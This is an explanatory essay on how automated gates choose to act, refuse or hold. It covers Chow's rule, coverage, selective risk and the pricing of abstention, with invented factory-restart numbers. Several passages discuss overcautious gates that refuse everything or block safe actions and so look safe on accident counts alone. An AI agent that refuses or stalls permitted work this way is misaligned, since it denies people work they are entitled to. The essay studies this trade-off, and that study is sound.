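# Acting, refusing or holding: the price of abstention and the risk of acting on stale information

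## The three choices and what each can cost

Automated systems increasingly carry out actions as well as recommend them. A factory controller starts a press. A software agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and calls other programs to do it, sends a payment or deletes a record. The gate is the component that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead. It can act, which means carrying out the action now; refuse, which means dropping it for good; or hold, which means postponing it and deciding again after more time or a new check. Abstention covers both refusing and holding.

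Much of the theory here was developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, which can only answer or decline to answer. Actions need a third option, because a proposed action may be wrong, in which case waiting won't help, or the gate may only lack a fact that somebody could look up. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a pause for the second case. The pause blocks the agent's next step without ending the task, specifies what is missing, and leads to a question, one limited check or a handover to a person.

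The losses from each choice also differ. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a gate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, with a table of losses for executing, asking and refusing. Asking counts as a hold, since the action waits for the reply. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a work cell that stocks three kinds of bolt. Executing an ambiguous instruction has a loss of 5, refusing it has a loss of 3, and asking which bolt is meant has a loss of 0. If the robot can't ask, it loses at least 3. If it can't refuse, it must ask about instructions that break a safety rule. That has a loss of 2, because a person who insists may get the robot to go ahead, while refusing has a loss of 0.

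### A machine that somebody wants to restart

Suppose a machine has stopped behind its guard, the fence or cage that keeps people away from the moving parts. An operator asks the control system to restart the machine. The last reading from the sensor inside the guard showed nobody there.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (text on EUR-Lex) requires either that the operator can make sure from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while somebody is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to leave the danger zone or prevent the start.

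The restart is safe and correct only if nobody is inside the guard. A fact that an action depends on in this way is a premise of the action, and an action can have several. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry stored facts from one session to the next. It counts as a premise anything that must be true for an action to be possible, correctly filled in and permitted.

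A safe restart has a loss of 0, and a restart on a false premise has a loss of L = 100. Refusing has a loss of κ = 5 from lost production, and holding for an hour to get a new reading has a loss of c = 1. All four numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Choice | Nobody inside | Somebody inside |
|---|---|---|
| Act: restart now | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse | 5 | 5 |
| Hold for an hour | 1, plus the loss from the next decision | 1, plus the loss from the next decision |

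Refusing costs 5 in both columns because the production line stands idle whether or not anybody is inside. This is a modelling choice, and Derner instead assigns a cost of 4 to refusing a clear instruction and 0 to refusing an unsafe one. The row for holding also depends on the default behaviour, which is what the system and the world do while the gate holds. Here we assume that the machine stays still and endangers nobody.

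Some readers will fairly object to putting an injury and an hour's output on the same scale. The numbers are better read as priorities than as measurements, and Derner treats the robot's losses this way. Wang and colleagues warn that choosing the numbers in such a table means deciding whose losses count and by how much. Only the ratios between entries affect the gate's decisions, so multiplying every entry by ten would change nothing.

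### Old readings

How old is the reading? The standard measure comes from research on communication networks. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, write u(t) for the time stamp on the freshest reading that has arrived by time t, and define the age of information as

Δ(t) = t − u(t).

Suppose the sensor scans the guarded area at 9:00, the network delivers the result at 9:02, and the operator asks for the restart at 9:40. The result's age is then 40 minutes, because age is measured from the scan and includes the two minutes in transit. If the sensor scans again at 9:41 and that result arrives at 9:43, the age drops to two minutes, then rises again.

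Staleness differs slightly from age. A reading or record is stale if it may no longer match the world when the gate uses it. The 40-minute-old reading could still be right, and one taken two seconds ago could be wrong if somebody has just stepped through the gate in the fence. Yates and colleagues describe a common way to link age and staleness, using a penalty that can rise with age but never fall. How well any such penalty tracks the danger of a particular action is a separate question. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out the same problem in software, where an agent working in a web browser may rely on a view of a page that has since changed.

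What the gate should do depends on the loss from being wrong as well as on how stale the record is. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents there, checking the address is more trouble than the possible mistake. If it is about to send something valuable using the same record, it should confirm the address first, and decline if it cannot.

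### Expected loss

The gate cannot determine which column of the table applies. At best, it has a probability p that the premise is false. The way to compare the choices is by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Say that somebody turns out to be inside in 2 of every 100 situations like this one, so p = 0.02. The expected loss of restarting is

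0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.

A restart incurs a loss of 100 with probability p and no loss otherwise. At p = 0.02, a thousand restarts would lose about 2,000 in total, so the expected loss is 2 per restart. Refusing always incurs a loss of 5, so restarting is better at p = 0.02, but refusing is better at p = 0.10, where the expected loss of restarting is 10. The two are equal at p = κ/L = 0.05, where κ is the loss from refusing and L is the loss from a bad restart. The general form of this comparison is called Chow's rule. Holding adds 1 to the loss from the decision that follows, so its value depends on how the new reading might change that decision.

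The same arithmetic works with a third choice, asking. Suppose Derner's robot judges an instruction equally likely to be clear or unsafe. Executing it has an expected loss of 10, because the loss is 0 if the instruction is clear and 20 if it is unsafe. Refusing has an expected loss of 2, because the loss is 4 if the instruction is clear and 0 if it is unsafe. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, or 1.5 on average, so the robot should ask. Asking is best whenever the probability that the instruction is clear is between 40% and about 95%. Above that range the robot should execute the instruction, and below it the robot should refuse.

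### Coverage and selective risk

Expected loss needs a table of losses, and often nobody has one. Researchers who evaluate gates therefore tend to report two other quantities, both borrowed from classifiers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts. Selective risk is the average loss, or the error rate, among only those cases:

coverage = (cases in which the system acts) ÷ (all cases)

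selective risk = (total loss in the cases in which it acts) ÷ (cases in which it acts)

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, state both as averages over whatever process generates the cases. Let g(X) be 1 when the system acts on case X and 0 when it does not, let ℓ be the loss from acting, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Then

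coverage Φ = E[g(X)], and selective risk R = E[ℓ · g(X)] ÷ Φ.

The counting version appears in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), which describes the result as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error in a case the system let through.

It is easy to calculate selective risk with the wrong denominator. If a gate receives 1,000 requests, acts on 600 and causes one accident, the selective risk is 1 in 600. The accident rate over all requests is 1 in 1,000, which can fall just because the gate acts less often. Papers use both measures, sometimes under similar names. The main harm figure in Wang and colleagues divides harmful executions by all the cases that the gate could judge.

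Holds also complicate the count, because the classical definitions don't cover a case that is still waiting. Wang and colleagues wait until the case ends and count it toward coverage if an approved action eventually happened, whether after a check or a new plan. That seems sensible, but coverage then doesn't reflect delay, so a control system that holds every restart for an hour and then restarts could report 100% coverage.

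### Two ways to look good

A gate that refuses every action never allows a harmful one. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that rejecting every input trivially achieves zero risk, although strictly this zero is a convention, because their formula then divides zero by zero. A gate that allows every action has perfect coverage, but neither gate can tell a safe restart from a dangerous one.

In this example, the control system receives 1,000 restart requests, and somebody is inside the guard in 20 of them. The example ignores holds, and its two careful gates, like the losses, are invented. A benign block occurs when the gate stops an action that would have been safe.

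| Gate | Coverage | Accidents | Selective risk (error rate) | Benign blocks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on everything | 100% | 20 | 2.00% | 0 | 2,000 |
| Careful gate | 90% | 4 | 0.44% | 84 | 900 |
| Very careful gate | 60% | 1 | 0.17% | 381 | 2,100 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0 | undefined | 980 | 5,000 |

Ranking these gates by accidents alone favors the one that refuses everything, while ranking them by coverage alone favors the one that never refuses, so a report on a gate has to give both numbers. Even both numbers are not enough to decide between the two careful gates, because the better choice also depends on the size of the losses. The very careful gate has the lower selective risk, but with these losses its total loss is higher than that of having no gate at all. If the loss from an accident rises to 1,000, the order changes, and the total loss is 3,000 for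 the very careful gate, 4,500 for the careful one and 20,000 for acting on everything.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They tested gates in a simulated environment that they had changed after the agent stored its memories. Always proceeding gave 100% coverage and caused harm in 66.67% of cases. That rate depends on how many changes the team introduced, so it is not an estimate of how often memories fail in ordinary use. Their own gate let through no harmful actions at 44.17% coverage. A gate that declines everything would also let through no harmful actions, so the team reports coverage next to every safety figure.

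Another remedy is to test agents on paired tasks, so that always acting or always refusing scores zero. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs. The agent should do the task in one version but not in the other, where a single change, such as a contradictory record or a broken tool, makes acting wrong. It scores only if it gets both versions right. An agent that acts at random with probability q, whatever the task, gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter. The best of the 17 language models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

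Many older tests lack this protection. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe two findings by other teams. Graders for web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card. On a well-known benchmark for tool-using agents, a program that returned only empty responses scored 38%, ahead of GPT-4o.

### Four views of the balance

There are broadly four positions on how a gate should choose.

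- Put a price on abstention: state what refusing costs, in the same units as harm, and take the choice with the lowest expected loss.
- Set a limit: fix the highest selective risk or the lowest coverage that is tolerable, and then do as well as possible on the other measure.
- Treat a hold as time to check: wait when the information that will arrive is worth more than the delay.
- Block actions that rest on old information: once a reading passes a certain age, nothing that depends on it goes ahead until a new one arrives.

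The first two have long been used with classifiers, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives separate mathematical models for the price of abstention and the two kinds of limit. For the third, *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) weighs the gain from new information against the cost of delay at each stage of a decision. The fourth is familiar in engineering. The regulation on EUR-Lex requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time, and this stop does not depend on an estimate of how likely trouble is.

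Putting a price on abstention requires values for κ and L. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) observes that these costs depend on the field, the users' preferences and the application's constraints, and that a wrong figure skews the threshold. Setting a limit instead avoids the need for these values, but somebody still has to choose the limit. Whether holding is safe depends on the system's default behaviour. An idle press is harmless, but a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane may not be.

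Blocking actions based on the age of their information is justified only if acting on older information is more dangerous. The case for it also depends on whether a system's confidence drops as its information goes stale. If it reliably did, a gate would have less need to check the information's age. All four views also need to account for how many safe actions a gate stops in practice, and how that harms the people who were waiting for them.

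## The case for putting a price on abstention

Suppose the restart gate refuses every request for which p, the probability that somebody is inside the guard, is above 1%. With an accident loss of L = 100, refusing a request at p = 1.1% avoids an expected loss of only 1.1, and it stops the production line. Whoever chose the 1% threshold is therefore treating a stopped line as a loss of about 1, even though nobody at the factory has written down a figure. If the factory's accounts put that loss at 5, either the threshold or the accounts are wrong.

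The main argument for stating a price openly is that anyone can do this calculation for any threshold. A gate with a threshold already trades accidents against lost work at some rate. If that rate is written down, people can argue about it and change it when the order book changes.

Unstated prices also tend to differ from one gate to the next, which is wasteful. Suppose a factory has two identical presses, and the gate on press A refuses a restart when the probability of an accident, p, is above 1%, while the gate on press B refuses above 10%. If gate A allowed one more restart at p = 2% and gate B refused one more at p = 9%, the factory would refuse as many requests as before, but the expected number of accidents would fall by 0.07. Such swaps are possible as long as the thresholds differ and requests keep arriving with values of p between them.

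### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for machines that read printed characters, such as the magnetic-ink digits on checks, in two papers from 1957 and 1970, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977). Chow's machine could either name a character or reject it and send it to a second scan or a person. This makes "reject" closer to a hold than to a refusal, but the derivation requires only a penalty for not answering.

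Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and a rejection d. For an input x, the machine has a probability P(k | x) for each class k, here each possible character. If it answers k, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(k | x), and this is also the expected loss of answering k. The best answer is therefore the most probable class. Write m(x) for the probability of that class. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − m(x), rejecting has a loss of d, and so the machine should answer when

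1 − m(x) ≤ d, which is the same as m(x) ≥ 1 − d.

That is Chow's rule. Suppose a smudged digit is a 7 with probability 0.85 and a 1 with probability 0.12. At d = 0.2 the threshold for answering is 0.8, so the machine should answer 7. At d = 0.1 the threshold rises to 0.9, so it should reject the digit.

The rule picks the smaller expected loss in every case, so no other rule that uses the same probabilities can have a lower average loss. This rule is still the usual definition of optimal rejection, for instance in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025). Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers but not for blanks use the same idea, and some tests of language models now do too.

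With two classes, rejecting can be worthwhile only if d is below 1/2. The more probable class always has a probability of at least 1/2, so guessing it has an expected loss of at most 1/2. *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss* (Bartlett and Wegkamp, 2008) restricts d to this range for the same reason. With ten digits, the most probable class can have a probability as low as 1/10, so rejecting can be worthwhile at any d below 0.9.

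Real costs don't come as 0, d and 1. Chow gives the conversion in the 1970 paper. If a correct answer costs W_c, a rejection W_r and an error W_e, the machine should reject when m(x) is below 1 − t, where

t = (W_r − W_c) ÷ (W_e − W_c).

Costs of 0, 5 and 100 give t = 0.05.

The same paper contains a more general version of the argument about the 1% threshold. Plot the error rate E against the rejection rate R while the threshold t moves. Chow proved that the slope of this curve is

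dE/dR = −t.

Lowering t a little adds only borderline cases to the rejections. The machine would have been wrong in about a fraction t of those cases and right in the rest. So anyone who picks a point on the curve because the error rate there looks acceptable has also picked t, the price of a rejection relative to the price of an error.

The price of abstention, d, can be set without thinking of it as a price. Bartlett and Wegkamp point out that d is also the highest probability of error tolerable in any one case, so a safety engineer who will accept a 5% chance of a false premise but not a 6% chance has already set d.

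### From answers to actions

A gate does not choose among classes. It has one proposed action in front of it, and by the earlier comparison of expected losses it should act when

pL ≤ κ, or p ≤ κ/L.

For the restart this is the 5% found earlier. The cap at 1/2 doesn't carry over. A classifier that finds one of two classes improbable can always name the other, but there is no opposite of restarting a press. If a stopped line cost 60 and an accident 100, the gate should act at any p up to 60%. (One hopes nobody ever has a machine like that.)

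Lost coverage is only a loss when the action would have been safe. If somebody was inside the guard, refusing the restart gave up nothing worth having, because the restart would have hurt that person and stopped the line anyway. On this view κ applies only in the column where the premise is true. The expected loss of refusing becomes (1 − p)κ, and the gate should act when

pL ≤ (1 − p)κ, or p ≤ κ/(L + κ).

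That is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Derner's robot had losses of this kind. Chow had already allowed for them in 1957 by letting the loss from a rejection depend on what the character really was.

The right version depends on what the figure of 100 for an accident includes. Only the differences within a column affect the choice, since adding the same amount to every entry in it raises all the options equally. If the 100 already includes the output lost afterwards, and the line also stands idle after a refusal, κ belongs in both columns and the threshold is 5%. If the 100 covers only the injury, the idle time when somebody is inside is lost whether the gate restarts the line or refuses, so it cancels out and the threshold is 4.8%. Counting each safe restart as a gain of 5 and each refusal as zero also gives 4.8%. You can check this using Chow's formula with W_c = −5, W_r = 0 and W_e = 100.

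The gap is small here because an accident is penalized twenty times as heavily as a refusal. When the two penalties are closer, the gap is large enough to matter. At κ = 50 and L = 100, for example, the thresholds are 50% and 33%.

### A thousand restart requests

The table below has 1,000 invented restart requests in four groups. The gate has the right p for each group, and κ applies in both columns.

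| Requests | p | Expected loss from acting | Loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 300 | 3,000 | Act |
| 250 | 3% | 750 | 1,250 | Act |
| 100 | 8% | 800 | 500 | Refuse |
| 50 | 30% | 1,500 | 250 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 3.35% on average | 3,350 | 5,000 | |

Acting on every request has an expected loss of 3,350, and refusing every request has a loss of 5,000. The priced rule acts on the 850 requests in the first two groups and refuses the other 150, for an expected loss of 300 + 750 + 500 + 250 = 1,800.

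The average p is 3.35%, which is below the threshold, so a gate that used only the average would act on all 1,000 requests and lose 3,350. The saving of 1,550 therefore requires both the price and a p that separates the bad requests from the good ones.

The table also shows Chow's slope. Refusing the riskiest 50 requests avoids 15 expected accidents, or 30 per 100 refusals. Refusing the next group avoids 8 per 100, and refusing the one after that avoids only 3. A manager who stops after the second group is willing to refuse 100 restarts to avoid 8 accidents, but not to avoid 3.

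In this population, any κ between 3 and 8 leads to the same decisions. Suppose the true figure is 5, which gives an expected loss of 1,800. If the factory uses 10, the gate also acts on the requests at 8%, and the expected loss rises to 2,100. If it uses 2, the gate refuses the requests at 3%, and the expected loss is 2,300. Both are still much better than acting on everything or refusing everything. I think this is the best reply to the usual complaint that nobody knows κ. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and models, calls it a major drawback that somebody has to fix the rejection cost beforehand, which is not always possible. In a population with most of its requests near the threshold, a small error in κ would flip more decisions but matter even less for each request.

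A small error in κ can change the decision on a request close to the threshold, but acting and refusing have almost the same expected loss there, so the wrong choice adds little loss. At p = 4.9%, for example, wrongly refusing gives a loss of 5, compared with an expected loss of 4.9 for acting.

The price also lets the factory forecast its accidents. Every request that the gate acts on has a p of at most 5%, so if the probabilities are right, the accident rate among those requests cannot exceed 5%. The forecast is 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 accidents in 850 restarts, or about 1.2%. If the factory has 30 accidents instead, it learns that its values of p are too low. Chow derived the general form of this forecast, which gives the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds. This is useful because rejections are easy to count, while finding errors usually takes a person.

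Charging κ only when the refused action would have been safe changes none of these decisions, because no group lies between 4.8% and 5%. The expected loss of the priced rule falls to 1,685, because somebody was inside in an expected 23 of the 150 refusals.

### Two thresholds for three choices

A single threshold separates acting from refusing. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed a theory of three-way decisions, in which the options are to accept, to reject or not to commit. For a gate these are acting, refusing and holding. Each option needs a loss for each state of the premise:

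| Choice | Premise true | Premise false | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | a₀ | a₁ | 0 and 100 |
| Hold | h₀ | h₁ | 1 and 1 |
| Refuse | r₀ | r₁ | 5 and 0 |

In the example, a refusal adds to the loss only when the action would have been safe. The example also assumes that the check during a hold always gives the right answer, so a hold adds 1 to the loss for the delay, and the gate then makes the correct choice with no further loss.

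Holding is better than acting when (1 − p)h₀ + p·h₁ is less than (1 − p)a₀ + p·a₁. Collecting the terms in p gives the lower threshold:

p > (h₀ − a₀) ÷ [(h₀ − a₀) + (a₁ − h₁)] = 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%.

Comparing refusing with holding in the same way gives the upper one:

p > (r₀ − h₀) ÷ [(r₀ − h₀) + (h₁ − r₁)] = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%.

The gate should act when p is at most 1%, hold when it is between 1% and 80%, and refuse when it is above 80%. The same two comparisons give the 40% and 95% in Derner's example, where the probability that the instruction is clear replaces p.

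Of the 1,000 requests, the gate would now act on 600 and hold 400, for an expected loss of 300 + 400 = 700, compared with 1,685 without the option to hold. Most of that improvement depends on the check being perfect. A sensor that sometimes misses people would raise h₁, and with it the lower threshold. If the delay caused a loss of more than about 4.8 per hold, the two thresholds would cross and the gate would never hold.

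### Training on the priced loss

So far we have assumed that the gate is given its probabilities. In practice, a program has to learn from past cases when to answer and when to abstain, and there are two ways to include the price of abstention in that learning.

The simpler way, which Herbei and Wegkamp studied in 2006, is to estimate the probabilities first and then apply Chow's rule to the estimates. Bartlett and Wegkamp report that the extra loss from using estimates depends on how accurate they are and on how often the true probability lies near d or 1 − d. An error in the estimate does no harm unless it moves a case across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with d = 0.2, where a program can answer if the probability is known to be above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A restart gate likewise needs little more than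 an estimate on the correct side of 5%.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that good probabilities can be hard to get, especially from deep neural networks. The second way avoids needing them by training directly on the priced loss. The program produces a score f(x) for each case, where a positive score means "nobody inside", a negative one means "somebody inside" and a score near zero means abstain. The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and d for abstaining. Training nudges the program's settings in whatever direction lowers the loss, but a small nudge usually changes no answers, so the loss stays flat and gives no direction. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) leaves an existing predictor alone and trains only the part that rejects, much as one would add a gate to a finished agent. It shows that minimizing its version of the loss is NP-hard,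 which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced the staircase with a sloping line. Let y be +1 if nobody was inside and −1 if somebody was, and let z = y·f(x), so that z is positive when the score is on the correct side. Their substitute loss is

- 1 − az when z is below 0, with a = (1 − d)/d
- 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1
- 0 when z is 1 or more.

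The price of abstention enters through the steep slope a. Let η be the probability that nobody is inside. A score of 0, which means abstaining, has a substitute loss of 1 either way. A score of 1 has a loss of 0 if nobody is inside and 1 + a = 1/d if somebody is, so its expected loss is (1 − η)/d. This is below 1 exactly when η is above 1 − d, which is Chow's rule again. At d = 0.05, a confident wrong answer has a loss of 20 and an abstention has a loss of 1, the same ratio as 100 to 5.

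They proved that scores minimizing the substitute loss also minimize the real loss. They also bounded how much real loss imperfect training can add. If the program abstains whenever its score is between −1/2 and 1/2, its real loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2d times the excess in its substitute loss. At d = 0.05, that factor is one tenth.

In this method, a single score decides both the answer and whether to give one. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri showed in *Learning with Rejection* (2016) that this can be too restrictive. For example, cases might lie along a line, with the best simple predictor switching from one answer to the other at some point and the unreliable cases all at one far end. A program that abstains when its score is near zero would then abstain around the switching point instead of at that end. Their method trains two functions together, one for the answer and one for whether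 to abstain.

With a rejection cost of 0.25, the new method had a lower average loss than the Bartlett and Wegkamp method on six of seven public datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043, even though the new method abstained less often (5.2% of cases against 9.3%). Abstaining every time would have given a loss of 0.25. The older method did worse than that on the haberman dataset, with a loss of 0.261 despite abstaining in 87.5% of cases. The new method did only slightly better than that on the liver dataset, where it abstained in 98% of cases and had a loss of 0.248. These are small classification problems, very different from running a factory or a software agent, but they show that a program trained with a price on abstention can do worse than one that never answers.

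Building the price into training makes it harder to change later. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that when one algorithm learns the predictor and the rejector together, even a slight change in the costs means retraining the whole model. A factory whose price changes with the order book would do better to estimate p separately and keep κ and L as editable numbers.

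### When some refusals cost more than others

A fixed price ignores differences in how much harm an abstention causes. Refusing to restart a press just before the end of a shift may do almost no harm, but refusing while hot material is setting inside it may ruin the press.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 requests at p = 8% are urgent and the price of refusing is 20 for each of them and 1.25 for each of the other 80. The average is still 5. With a fixed price of 5, the gate refuses all 100, for a loss of 500. If it uses the right price for each request, its threshold is 20% for the urgent ones and 1.25% for the rest. It then acts on the 20 urgent requests, for an expected loss of 160, and refuses the others, for a loss of 100. The total expected loss for all 1,000 requests falls from 1,800 to 1,560.

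The mathematics allows for this easily. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* writes the price as c(x), a function of the case, and Cortes and colleagues do the same before assuming a constant for simplicity. The gate then acts when p(x) ≤ κ(x)/L(x). Getting the numbers is harder, because the gate must determine κ(x) at the moment of the decision from things it can observe, such as the temperature of the press or the time left in the shift. The operator asking for the restart probably shouldn't supply the price, because they could get any request through by calling it urgent. If the tenth refusal of the day costs more than the first, the price also depends on what the gate did earlier, so a formula based only on the current request will be wrong.

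When prices vary, p also has to be accurate across the whole range of thresholds, from 1.25% to 20%, rather than only around 5%. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They got better results on satellite-type sensor images with a separate threshold for each class. The problem is worse for open-ended output. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that a model writing image captions has no finite list of answers to spread the probability over, so reliable probabilities are often impossible to obtain.

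Errors in p can easily increase the loss more than errors in the price. Suppose the 250 requests at 3% are really at 9%, perhaps because the readings behind them are out of date. The gate still acts on them, and the expected loss of the priced rule rises from 1,800 to 3,300. A gate with the correct p would have refused them and lost 2,300. Lowering κ from its correct value of 5 to 2 would also make the gate refuse them, but only because the wrong price would happen to offset the wrong probability. Any other rule that relies on the same p is open to the same kind of error.

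Pricing the urgent requests separately saved 240, but only by acting on 20 more requests at p = 8%, which adds 1.6 expected accidents. Someone who thinks that more production never justifies extra injuries will reject that trade whatever prices are used, so better numbers cannot answer the objection. They will want a limit on risk instead, which is one of the alternatives that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out.

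## The case for a limit in place of a price

Setting a price on abstention requires deciding how many hours of lost output are as bad as one injury. Many people won't answer that, and those who do give very different figures. Yet the same people can often agree that at most 1% of restarts may end in an accident, or that the gate must let through at least 90% of requests. Those who favor a limit would therefore specify one instead of a price.

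Franc, Prusa and Voracek point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a rejection cost is hard to state when errors and rejections come in different physical units. Franc and Prusa (2019) give medical diagnosis as an example in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*. Someone has to invent a common unit before a missed illness can be weighed against an hour of a specialist's time.

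Engineering specifications often set a limit on error. El-Yaniv and Wiener imagine a designer who asks for, say, at most 2% error and wants the classifier that answers as many cases as possible within that limit.

### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener's name for putting a gate on a classifier is selective classification. Each setting of the gate gives one coverage and one selective risk, and the best achievable pairs form the risk-coverage curve. Here are some points on the curve for the 1,000 restart requests used earlier, if the gate admits the safest requests first:

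| Restarts | Highest p admitted | Expected accidents | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.50% |
| 750 | 3% | 7.5 | 1.00% |
| 850 | 3% | 10.5 | 1.24% |
| 950 | 8% | 18.5 | 1.95% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 33.5 | 3.35% |

A manager can see that a selective risk of 1% comes with 75% coverage, and that no gate can achieve 0.4% because even the safest requests have a p of 0.5%. This is useful to know before promising anything to a regulator.

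El-Yaniv and Wiener found a case in which a learner can meet a risk limit of zero. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. It crosses out every rule that disagrees with any past case, and answers a new case only when all the remaining rules agree on it. The right rule is always among those remaining, so the answer can't be wrong. The share of cases refused shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of past cases. With an infinite family of rules, that share may not shrink at all. For linear classifiers, for example, some distributions of cases force any learner that guarantees zero risk to refuse everything.

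The proof also assumes a noise-free problem, in which the inputs determine the answer. Restarting the press isn't noise-free, because the same sensor reading can occur whether the cage is empty or occupied. For this factory, only a gate that never restarts the press meets a limit of zero.

Papers that compare methods usually reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek explain that this area is the expected selective risk when the coverage target is picked uniformly at random. For the restart requests, it is about 0.8%.

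Traub, Bungert and colleagues object to this summary in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error in the most confident case counts at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is divided by only a few accepted cases. With 1,000 cases, that error adds nearly eleven times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking. They propose dividing by all cases instead, which reduces the ratio to two. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, this change altered the top three on five.

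On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than its rival but still scored worse on the usual area measure. The cause was a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, take the opposite view of this weighting. They use the usual area under the curve to reward language models during training, and they want confident errors to weigh heavily because confident answers remain as the threshold gets stricter. That is reasonable if the threshold is not yet known and the labels are clean. With noisy labels, Traub and colleagues have the stronger argument. A factory that has already fixed its limit doesn't need either area, because it can use the curve's value at that limit.

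### Three problems with one kind of solution

Franc, Prusa and Voracek compare three problems that a designer might set:

- In the cost-based problem, the designer states the price of rejecting and minimizes the expected loss.
- In the bounded-improvement problem, the designer sets a ceiling on selective risk and maximizes coverage.
- In the bounded-abstention problem, the designer sets a floor under coverage and minimizes selective risk.

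They proved that a threshold on the expected loss of acting, like the one in Chow's rule, solves all three. The only addition is that when the expected loss exactly equals the threshold, the system may have to act with some fixed probability between 0 and 1.

When coverage has a minimum, the reason is the same as for the two presses with different thresholds. The gate can lower its risk at the same coverage by replacing requests it acts on with safer ones it had refused, until no refused request is safer than any it acts on.

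A ceiling on the average accident risk per restart lets safer restarts offset riskier ones. Suppose the ceiling is 1%. Each restart at p = 0.5% is half a percentage point below it, so 600 of them leave room for 600 × 0.005 = 3 more expected accidents. A restart at 3% exceeds the ceiling by two points and uses 0.02 of that room, while a restart at 8% uses 0.07. To allow the most restarts, the gate uses the room on those at 3%, which adds 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 restarts for a total of 750.

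But there are 250 requests at 3%, and the gate has no basis for choosing among them. To act on an average of 150, it acts on each with probability 0.6. With a price, this random choice is unnecessary, because a request exactly at the threshold has the same expected loss whether or not the gate acts on it. Random choice is also unnecessary when p varies smoothly and hardly any requests share a value. Where it is still needed, somebody will have to explain to an operator that the press is idle because of a random number.

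Applied to the 1,000 requests, the three problems give these results:

| What the factory fixes | Threshold on p | Restarts | Expected accidents | Total loss if κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of refusing, κ = 5 | 5% | 850 | 10.5 | 1,800 |
| Selective risk of at most 1% | 3% | 750 | 7.5 | 2,000 |
| Coverage of at least 90% | 8% | 900 | 14.5 | 1,950 |

None of the three strictly needs p itself. Franc and Prusa show that any score will do if it ranks cases by expected loss, since the designer can then tune the threshold on past data. Good probabilities don't guarantee a good ranking. The gate that used only the average p of 3.35% was right on average, but no threshold could make it useful. Luo and colleagues also distinguish good probabilities from good ranking in language models, and Rabanser concludes that calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies,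 cannot fix ranking errors by itself.

### The price that a limit implies

Like any threshold on p, the two limits imply a price of refusing. With an accident loss of 100, the 1% ceiling gives a threshold of 3%, which implies a price of 3, although nobody at the factory chose that price. The 90% floor implies a price of 8. Franc and Prusa give the general relation, in which the threshold equals the ceiling plus an amount b that depends on the mix of cases. Here b is 2%, and the resulting 3% serves as the rejection cost in Chow's rule.

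If a lost request is worth 5, the ceiling's total loss is 2,000, which is 200 more than the priced rule's. This need not persuade the ceiling's defenders, because they dispute the figure of 5. If a lost request is worth only 2, the ceiling's total loss is 1,250, while that of the rule priced at 5 is 1,350.

The implied price also changes with the traffic, which is more awkward for them. Suppose the number of easy requests doubles to 1,200 and nothing else changes. The room under the ceiling doubles to 6 expected accidents. The gate now acts on all 250 requests at 3%, which takes up 5 of the 6, and uses the rest to act on about 14 requests at 8%. The implied price rises from 3 to 8 only because there is more safe work to average over. A supplier whose gate is over its limit could exploit this by sending it many trivial requests.

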